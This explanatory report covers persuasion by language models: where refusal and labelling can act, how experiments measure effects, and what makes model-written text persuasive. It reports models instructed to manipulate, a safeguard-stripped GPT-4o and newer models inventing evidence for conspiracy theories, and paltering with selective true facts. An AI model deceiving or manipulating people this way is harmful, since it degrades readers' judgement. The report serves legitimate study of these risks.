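# Refusing and labelling persuasive content written by language models

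## Persuasion, manipulation and the points where a policy can act

Language models produce text in reply to written requests. People use them to draft speeches, adverts, fundraising appeals and social media posts, and companies use them to run chatbots. A good deal of this text is persuasion, meaning communication intended to change what someone believes or does. Developers and lawmakers have two main ways of dealing with persuasive text that worries them. One is refusal, in which the model declines all or part of a request, with or without offering an alternative. The other is a label stating that AI wrote the text or what the text is for.

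Most requests of this kind are mundane. Suppose a town is about to vote on a small property tax that would keep its library open at weekends. A resident who supports the tax asks a chatbot for a one-page letter urging her neighbours to vote yes, and the model writes it. She changes a few lines, prints 400 copies and puts them through letterboxes. A neighbour later reads his copy.

### Six points between the request and the reader

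Someone could step in at any of six points along the way.

1. Terms of use. Before typing anything, the resident accepted the company's rules on what customers may do with its chatbot. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a ban on political campaigning and lobbying among the company's ways of handling persuasion. Whether one resident's letter counts as campaigning depends on how the company reads its own ban.
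2. The model's trained behaviour. Developers train a model to comply with some requests and refuse others. The model has little to go on. As the company concedes in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely has any information about what the user will do with the text.
3. Filters and account monitoring. Separate software can block a request or a reply, and the developer's staff can look at what an account does over weeks. One library letter is unremarkable. Four thousand library letters from one account, each over the name of a different invented resident, are a covert influence campaign, and nobody could tell that from any single letter.
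4. Marking of the output. The developer can build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the generated text that software can detect and readers cannot see. The neighbour, holding a sheet of paper, is not going to run detection software on it.
5. A label shown by the deployer or platform. The deployer is the organisation that puts a model in front of the public in its own product. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has obliged chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, a rule whose effect Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, set out to test. A paper letter passes through no platform, so here only the resident could add a label.
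6. The reader's own judgement. The neighbour can tell that he is holding campaign material and discount it accordingly. Psychologists call this awareness that someone is trying to persuade you, and how, persuasion knowledge.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) offers an earlier map with four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the content, and belief formation. It covers organised propaganda, but its caution that influence operations don't need AI to succeed also applies to the library letter, since a resident whose chatbot refuses can write the letter herself.

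The people who can act at each of the six points also have different information. The developer can stop the letter altogether, but does not know who will receive it or whether its claims about the town budget are true. The neighbour may know the budget well but cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the letter.

### What separates persuasion from manipulation

Persuasion includes both honest argument and underhanded tactics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion by whether the target could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion changes what happens to people who refuse. A landlord coerces his tenants if he threatens to evict any who vote against the library, however good his arguments are. Persuasion changes how the target judges the options, but not the options themselves.

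Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the reader can examine. In the library letter, these might be the cost per household and the number of people who used to come on Saturdays. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues define output as manipulative if it meets all three of these conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour; it does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The resident would be manipulating her neighbours if she hinted that the whole street will find out who voted no. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. She would be deceiving her neighbours if she wrote that the library will close for good if the tax fails,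 knowing that it will only stay shut at weekends.

The three conditions depend on the text's likely effect on a reader, not on the model's intentions, so a developer does not have to decide whether a program has intentions at all. Where a purpose does matter, it can be that of the user who asked for the text or of the company that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and they disagree about the same cases that a rule has to sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most proposals into three families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses conscious reasoning, usually because it is hidden. This fits subliminal messages and misdirection, but it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are not hidden and which most people would call manipulative.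 The second defines manipulation as trickery, which includes inducing false beliefs and emotions that do not suit the situation. It accounts for the guilt trip, where the guilt is excessive, but still struggles with plain nagging. The third defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out misdirection. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers far more of the cases but does not explain what they have in common. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would condemn graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

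Rule-writers can at least accept the trickery view's point that emotion alone does not make a text manipulative. A letter about a failing flood wall, for example, ought to alarm its readers. Anthropic takes the same position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which permits them to appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant.

One-sidedness is harder to judge. A campaign letter leaves out the other side's best points by design. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to AI persuasion, and Anthropic counts selective emphasis among the ways its model could create a false impression. A neighbour who opens a letter headed "Vote Yes" expects selection and can allow for it, but if he asks a chatbot what the tax would do and gets the same paragraphs, he takes them for a balanced account. Since the wording could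 be identical, inspecting the text alone would not distinguish the two cases. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Persuasion can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when someone subverts the target's reasoning, whatever the result, while outcome harm occurs when persuasion leaves the target worse off.

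Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. Suppose the neighbour votes yes only because of the invented closure, and then happily spends his Saturdays in the library for a year. The resident has subverted his judgement, but the neighbour is better off. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Rational persuasion can lead to harm because it relies on the information people have, which may leave out an important fact. For example, someone might persuade a cook to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither the cook nor the persuader knows that the child is allergic to it.

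Public explanations tend to conflate the two harms. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that uses facts to help someone make a healthcare decision that benefits them with a model that uses fear to push them into one that damages their health. The two cases are clear, but they differ in both process and outcome, so the contrast doesn't show how to judge honest text that leads to a bad outcome or manipulative text that leads to a good one.

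Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Persuasive text that invents a library closure would almost certainly fall outside this prohibition.

Developers have a practical reason to consider process separately from outcome, because signs of the process are in the text before anyone sends it, whereas the outcome depends on the reader. For example, advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already too thin. A developer who judges by process will sometimes block text that would have hurt nobody, or even helped. Many philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh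 it. Exaggerating the odds of a crash to stop a drunk friend from driving is probably fine, but software that scans for exaggerated fear has no information about the friend.

### Who the target is, and whether the target can answer back

The resident supported the measure before she opened the chatbot. The library letter is meant to persuade other people, who never interact with the model.

Another common fear is that whoever controls a chatbot could use it to steer the millions of people who talk to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) illustrates this fear with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People also fear that such steering could be far more subtle than Grok's.

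Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, the claims a model makes in its own voice. A persuasive essay that a user requests is a performative assertion, because the user and the model both understand that it need not match the model's own view, so it is not a lie. The rules on avoiding harm then govern whether the model should help the user influence other people. That seems right as far as honesty towards the user goes, but the people the user wants to influence are not part of that understanding.

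The choice of tool therefore depends on who is being persuaded. A notice that "you are talking to an AI" reaches the chatbot's user but not the neighbour. Refusal may protect the neighbour, but it leaves the resident without help. El-Sayed and colleagues study both direct persuasion of a user and text that a user passes on word for word. They exclude general information about how persuasion works, such as a lesson in rhetoric, even if the student later misuses it.

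Unlike a letter, a chatbot can also adapt each answer to what the person has just written, and over a long exchange it can move someone in steps too small to notice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats among British adults. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. On a 100-point scale, the effect was roughly 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message. The static text therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and a campaign can post a letter to people who would never agree to a chat.

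### How experiments measure persuasion

Figures like these come from a standard kind of experiment, illustrated here with the library letter and invented numbers. Researchers ask 400 voters how strongly they support the tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign 200 voters to read the library letter and the other 200, the comparison group, to read a letter about recycling. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the library group averages 58 and the comparison group 53.

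Attitudes in the library group shifted by 8 points, but 3 of those points would have occurred without the letter, perhaps because the first round of questions set people thinking. The letter's effect is therefore 5 points. Random assignment justifies subtracting those 3 points because it makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the letter.

Researchers report such a result in several units. They can divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, to get an effect size that is comparable across scales. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the letter's effect is 0.2 standard deviations. They can also compare how many people are in favour. If 120 of the 200 library readers end up in favour, against 100 of 200 in the comparison group, support is 10 percentage points higher. The odds of support are 120 to 80, or 1.5, in one group and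 100 to 100, or 1, in the other, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The number of supporters is a fifth higher in this example, but people easily misread an odds ratio of 1.5 as meaning half as many supporters again.

How large a persuasive effect seems depends a good deal on the unit used to report it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) moved people by 0.36 standard deviations. The effect was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and 21 percentage points when the researchers recoded one question as a hypothetical vote.

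The meaning of a reported effect also depends on what the comparison group did. Hackenburg and colleagues subtract the views of people who had no persuasive conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a 12.6-point shift among people who talked to an unlabelled chatbot, but this is a before-and-after change. Every participant talked to the chatbot, because the study tested whether labels made a difference. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested a Google model for manipulation, gave their comparison group slanted information cards. An odds ratio of 1 in their results would mean that the chatbot did no better than the slanted cards, but it could still have persuaded people.

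### Showing that an effect is negligible

Much of the argument over labels concerns effects that researchers looked for and did not find, but a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the researchers now compare 200 people who read the library letter with 200 who read it under an AI-origin label, a notice that AI wrote it. The labelled group ends up 1 point lower, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, runs from −6 to +4. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. This does not show that the label had no effect, since the interval also includes −5, which would mean that the label had completely cancelled the letter's effect.

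Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the remedy. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can, however, name the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data rule out anything that large. Say they choose 3 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one against each bound:

$$t_L = \frac{(M_1 - M_2) - \Delta_L}{SE} \qquad t_U = \frac{(M_1 - M_2) - \Delta_U}{SE}$$

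Here $M_1 - M_2$ is the difference between the group averages (−1), $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ are the bounds (−3 and +3), and $SE$ is the standard error, the uncertainty in the difference. To declare the groups equivalent at the usual 5% error rate, the researchers need $t_L$ above about 1.65 and $t_U$ below about −1.65. With 200 people in each group, the standard error is 2.5 and $t_L$ is 0.8, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 in each group, the standard error drops to 0.79, $t_L$ rises to 2.5 and $t_U$ falls to −5.1, so the researchers can conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than 3 points. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between the bounds gives the same answer. In very large samples, an effect can be distinguishable from zero and still too small to matter.

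The result depends on the bounds. Medicine sometimes has good grounds for choosing them. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which patients with back pain report feeling slightly better once the difference reaches 9 millimetres. Political opinion has no such obvious threshold. Lakens suggests that researchers without one use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This is workable, but the bound then reflects the research budget more than anything a voter or regulator would care about.

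In a study of 1,500 British adults, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether a prominent AI label changed how much a persuasive chatbot shifted people's views. The difference between labelled and unlabelled conversations was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which falls within the bounds of ±3.7 points they had set in advance. The label could still have reduced the shift of about 13 points by a point or two, but the data rule out a reduction close to half.

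### What a survey experiment leaves out

A rating on a scale records only a stated opinion, so some newer experiments also measure actions. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour.

A more serious gap is that participants read the letter, or talk to the chatbot, because researchers pay them to, so the results show how persuasion affects people who receive it but not how many people would. Velez and colleagues tried to find out by building a general-purpose chatbot that people used in place of their usual one. For eight weeks it argued against the basic-income views of one randomly chosen group, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard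 deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. Basic income never came up for four in ten people in that group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This only partly explains the small effect. If the whole effect came from the other six in ten, their attitudes would still have moved by less than 0.06 standard deviations, so the passing remarks that did reach people were also weak.

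## What makes text from language models persuasive

Some attempts at persuasion by language models work far better than others, and the largest study of why is by Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They also checked the 466,769 factual claims the models made.

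Participants rated a political statement before and after chatting with a model instructed to change their mind. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers randomised which model each person talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it had information about the person, and which of eight strategies it was told to use. This let them compare how much each factor added to the model's persuasiveness.

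### Training and instructions count for more than size

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then post-train it with examples and feedback to shape how it answers. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation that went into pre-training. The versions they tested shifted attitudes by 9.4 points on average. Bigger models persuaded more, but several cheaper changes increased persuasiveness by as much or more.

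| Change | Added attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (about 9), which are probably much larger models. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in pre-training computation would add only 3.2 points, less than OpenAI gained between two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart.

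Nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company had changed the post-training, so the researchers tried two methods of their own. They trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made the models barely more persuasive. They also trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would persuade the person. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

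Choosing among draft replies raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That gain of about half is close to 51%, the largest the researchers report from post-training. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. The small model's result is a problem for any policy that relies on refusal, because someone with modest computing power and a stock of recorded conversations can turn a free model into a strong persuader, and a company can't prevent this by training its own chatbot to refuse.

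Changing a model's instructions can make it more persuasive without any training. A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, while one instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two respected campaigning techniques did worse than the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and the other was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

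### Volume of facts

Hackenburg and colleagues define a conversation's information density as the number of checkable factual claims it contains. In the letter about the library tax, "900 people used to visit on an average Saturday" would count as such a claim, but "a library is the heart of a town" would not.

The number of claims a model made per conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude shift. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the versions tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

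These are correlations, though, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a reply's length, tone and structure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause. Its experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, matched models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 against people with a strong incentive to win.

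The models shifted attitudes more than every group of human persuaders, by between 4.6 and 8.2 points. Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary online workers shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best tenth of the 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 after choosing the issues themselves and spending about eight paid hours on research.

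The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what the model would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their gain of 1 point was not statistically significant.

The gap between the models and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the models had produced 294 words in under a second. With these restrictions, the difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted models nearly 12 points lower on the strength of their arguments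 and on how much participants learned from them, but only 6 or 7 points lower on being enjoyable and understanding.

The restriction changed length, speed and number of facts together, so it can't prove that facts alone caused the difference in persuasion. Two other results support facts as the explanation. When the researchers entered the numbers of claims and words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups shifted attitudes.

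It is less clear why presenting many facts persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not distinguish between three explanations. Each fact may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The third explanation matters for the definition of manipulation, because text that persuades in this way looks like rational persuasion but exploits a mental shortcut.

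In election experiments, facts and evidence about policy moved voters more than discussion of the candidates' personalities did (Nature Asia, 2025). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. People moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

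### Confident wording

Facts may explain only part of what makes a model persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which is often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name, Liu, Salvi and colleagues attributed part of a model's advantage to how sure it sounded. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for accuracy. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

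Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for on 67.5% of questions, and the answer human persuaders argued for on 59.9%. The gap was wider when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right. Claude's truthful arguments raised that to 82.4%, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55.1%.

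Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14. Liu and colleagues tested whether five features of the text explained Claude's lead: its length, its emotional tone, and its use of hedges ("maybe"), boosters ("deeply") and maximizers ("completely", "totally"). When they considered all five together, only maximizers helped to explain it.

Later evidence suggests otherwise. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a follow-up, used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the models were more persuasive but used fewer maximizers, and adjusting for these words did not shrink their lead. Confident wording may help in a 70-word exchange about a trivia question, where there is little room for evidence, but it does not explain why models win longer arguments about policy.

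### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Instructing models to use facts made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. They used a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, attitudes shifted by 15.9 points. The models made 22 claims per conversation in this group, compared with an average of 6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

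More persuasive models tend to be less accurate. The evidence favours the explanation that a model pressed for more facts runs short of accurate ones and starts to produce inaccurate ones, over the explanation that false claims persuade better than true ones. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion. They also instructed one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy does not always hold, since imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making models less persuasive.

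Listeners do little to correct for false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The quiz-takers did better, probably because they sometimes knew the answer. After holding firmly to a correct answer that Claude had argued against, they went along with Claude on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%.

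In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. In the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Nature Asia quotes their warning that the errors spread even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

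### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth has an advantage. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in them. The result was encouraging, but it left open whether the same method would also increase such beliefs.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Results were similar with the ordinary version, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. These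 are before-and-after changes without a comparison group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

Arguing against a false theory had some advantages over arguing for it. Sixteen per cent of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started. When participants drafted a social media post, arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than arguments for it did.

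The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it argued for the theory, its arguments were only 64% as effective as before.

The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A model can select suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the reader draw a false conclusion, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find few errors.

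The fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False statements made up 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so of the three, the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

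### The dispute over targeting

Targeting means fitting a message to the traits of a particular person or group. Someone used to have to profile the recipients and write a version for each, but *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* raises the possibility that language models will do both.

An earlier version of that research, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), is a common source for the claim that targeting works. In it, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the debates one side received basic demographic information about the other. When GPT-4 had this information, the people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If 40 in 100 people would have moved after debating a human, that would mean about 55 in 100 after debating GPT-4. Without the information,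 GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. Both results compare GPT-4 with humans, and the fact that only one is significant does not establish that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile had significantly more influence than unmatched ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar pattern for real political advertisements on Facebook, which people rated as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience, a standard personality trait.

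Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. They tried three methods: putting the participant's initial view and reasons into the instructions, training models on conversations that included personal details, and letting the reward model use those details to choose replies. None added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the large advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured for conversation over a static message.

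The studies measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked readers how persuasive they found a message, among other questions, and the Facebook study relied on such ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people's views on the issue changed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can think more highly of a message without changing their attitude.

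Matz and colleagues matched messages to people's psychological traits, while Hackenburg and colleagues used age, gender, education, party, ideology and existing opinions. In a conversation, even a model with no advance information about a person can respond to what they say, so having that information may add less.

The larger study deserves more weight on political attitudes. Its 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the effect is probably real and almost certainly small. The models had no personality profiles, so the study does not show whether matching a political message to someone's personality would do more. These results give little reason to think that a targeted message is much more persuasive than a good generic one, though rules against targeting may have other justifications, such as privacy.

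### Manipulative cues

When people worry about manipulative machines, many think of appeals to fear and guilt. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to see how often Gemini 3 Pro uses such tactics and whether they work. The topics were public policy, personal finance and health.

One group of participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The researchers compared both groups with the people who read slanted cards.

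The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means turning the reader against some group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the public policy conversations, another language model acting as judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the replying model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal.

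Using more than three times as many cues did not make the model proportionally more influential. On public policy, both versions of the model had more influence than the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In health, it reversed more beliefs than the other version.

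Results for individual cues were also mixed. Beliefs were less likely to change when a conversation included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change when it included maligning a group or casting doubt on people's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with people's actions, such as signing a petition. The researchers did not randomise individual cues, so appeals to guilt may have been a response to people who were already resisting.

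The eight cues also leave out much of what the other experiments found effective. A reply could contain a dozen wrong statistics, or a dozen true ones that all support the same side, without matching any of the cues.

Velez and colleagues tested one-sidedness more directly in a side experiment in summer 2026, on a platform that ran DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account of the pros and cons or a more favourable one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Choosing which points to present can therefore shift opinion on its own, even when people want information rather than an argument.

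### Which features matter depends on the goal

A campaign may want to change people's minds or to get those who already agree to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments that tested whether models could get British adults to sign real petitions. Instructing a model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, a version's effect on attitudes had practically no correlation with its effect on signing.

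Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had. For a campaign that wants people to act, choosing whom to contact may therefore matter more than tailoring the message to each person.

Some facts move people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 raise money for Save the Children and told it to explain what an individual donation would achieve. Claude increased the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

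The best-supported way to change attitudes is to make many factual claims for one side of the question, in a text or conversation long enough to fit them. The claims need to look relevant, but the evidence does not show that they need to be true. A concrete next step and a clear account of what it will accomplish seem to matter more for prompting action. Targeting adds a little, and the evidence that fear, guilt and emphatic wording help is weak. An honest campaign letter and a dishonest one can share all the effective features, so measuring how persuasive a text is does not show whether it is honest.

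## Which tests a rule can apply, and what developers' rules say

Since a text's persuasiveness does not indicate whether it is honest, a rule that sorts requests needs another criterion. Developers and lawmakers have used seven: the topic, the truth of the claims, the technique, the targeting, whether the text conceals its source, the scale of the operation, and the likely harm. Most of their rules combine two or three of these. A model usually sees only the request, which contains almost none of the information that some of these tests require.

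### What a single request reveals

Topic is the easiest test to apply, because a request for a speech or a letter almost always reveals its subject. But the subject has no bearing on honesty. A ban on political advocacy blocks the library letter whether it reports the true cost per household or invents a closure. The boundaries between topics are also hard to draw. A message telling teenagers what smoking does to their lungs is health advice and one asking 18-year-olds to vote for a higher tobacco tax is politics, but the two could share most of their sentences.

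Topic rules make most sense when no version of the text would be acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model must refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join the terrorist group ISIS, even with a disclaimer. But it should agree to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Stalin had far more victims than ISIS, but an essay about him does not recruit anyone.

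A truth test requires the model to write only accurate claims. Instructing GPT-4o to do this weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories, but a model following the instruction can still mislead by omission. A model also can't check facts it has no access to. It may have the national figures on library use, for example, but perhaps only the librarian knows how many people came on Saturdays. Campaign speeches consist largely of predictions and value judgements, which nobody can look up.

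Some techniques are visible in the text, such as a false deadline. Sometimes the user names the technique, as in OpenAI's example of a request for a letter that "plays on my neighbor John's insecurities". A more careful user would ask for a friendly letter to someone who worries about money and feels let down by politicians. The model would then have to judge whether the letter's emotional appeals suit the facts, which raises the same problems as the truth test. A technique test also does not cover persuasion by sheer volume of facts.

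A request reveals targeting only if the user mentions the target. A campaign can avoid a targeting rule by asking for one letter about rents and another about pensions, then deciding which households get which. Plenty of targeting is also innocent, as when a teacher writes differently for teenagers than for their parents. Because personalisation makes messages only slightly more persuasive, a targeting rule probably does not prevent much persuasion.

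A request for forty letters from forty invented residents is obviously an attempt to conceal the source, but a request for one letter in the first person could come from a resident or from a public relations firm. The model can put the sponsor's name at the bottom, but the user can delete it. Writing for someone else is also an ordinary job, and few people feel deceived when a mayor reads out a speech written by an aide.

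Scale is a property of the whole operation, so a single request may not show it. A request for 4,000 different letters does, but someone can also ask for one letter and print it 4,000 times. The developer can count an account's requests over weeks, but this misses part of the operation if the operator spreads requests across many accounts or several companies' models. OpenAI leaves spam and scams mainly to safeguards outside the model, because these abuses depend on what people do with a text after the model has generated it.

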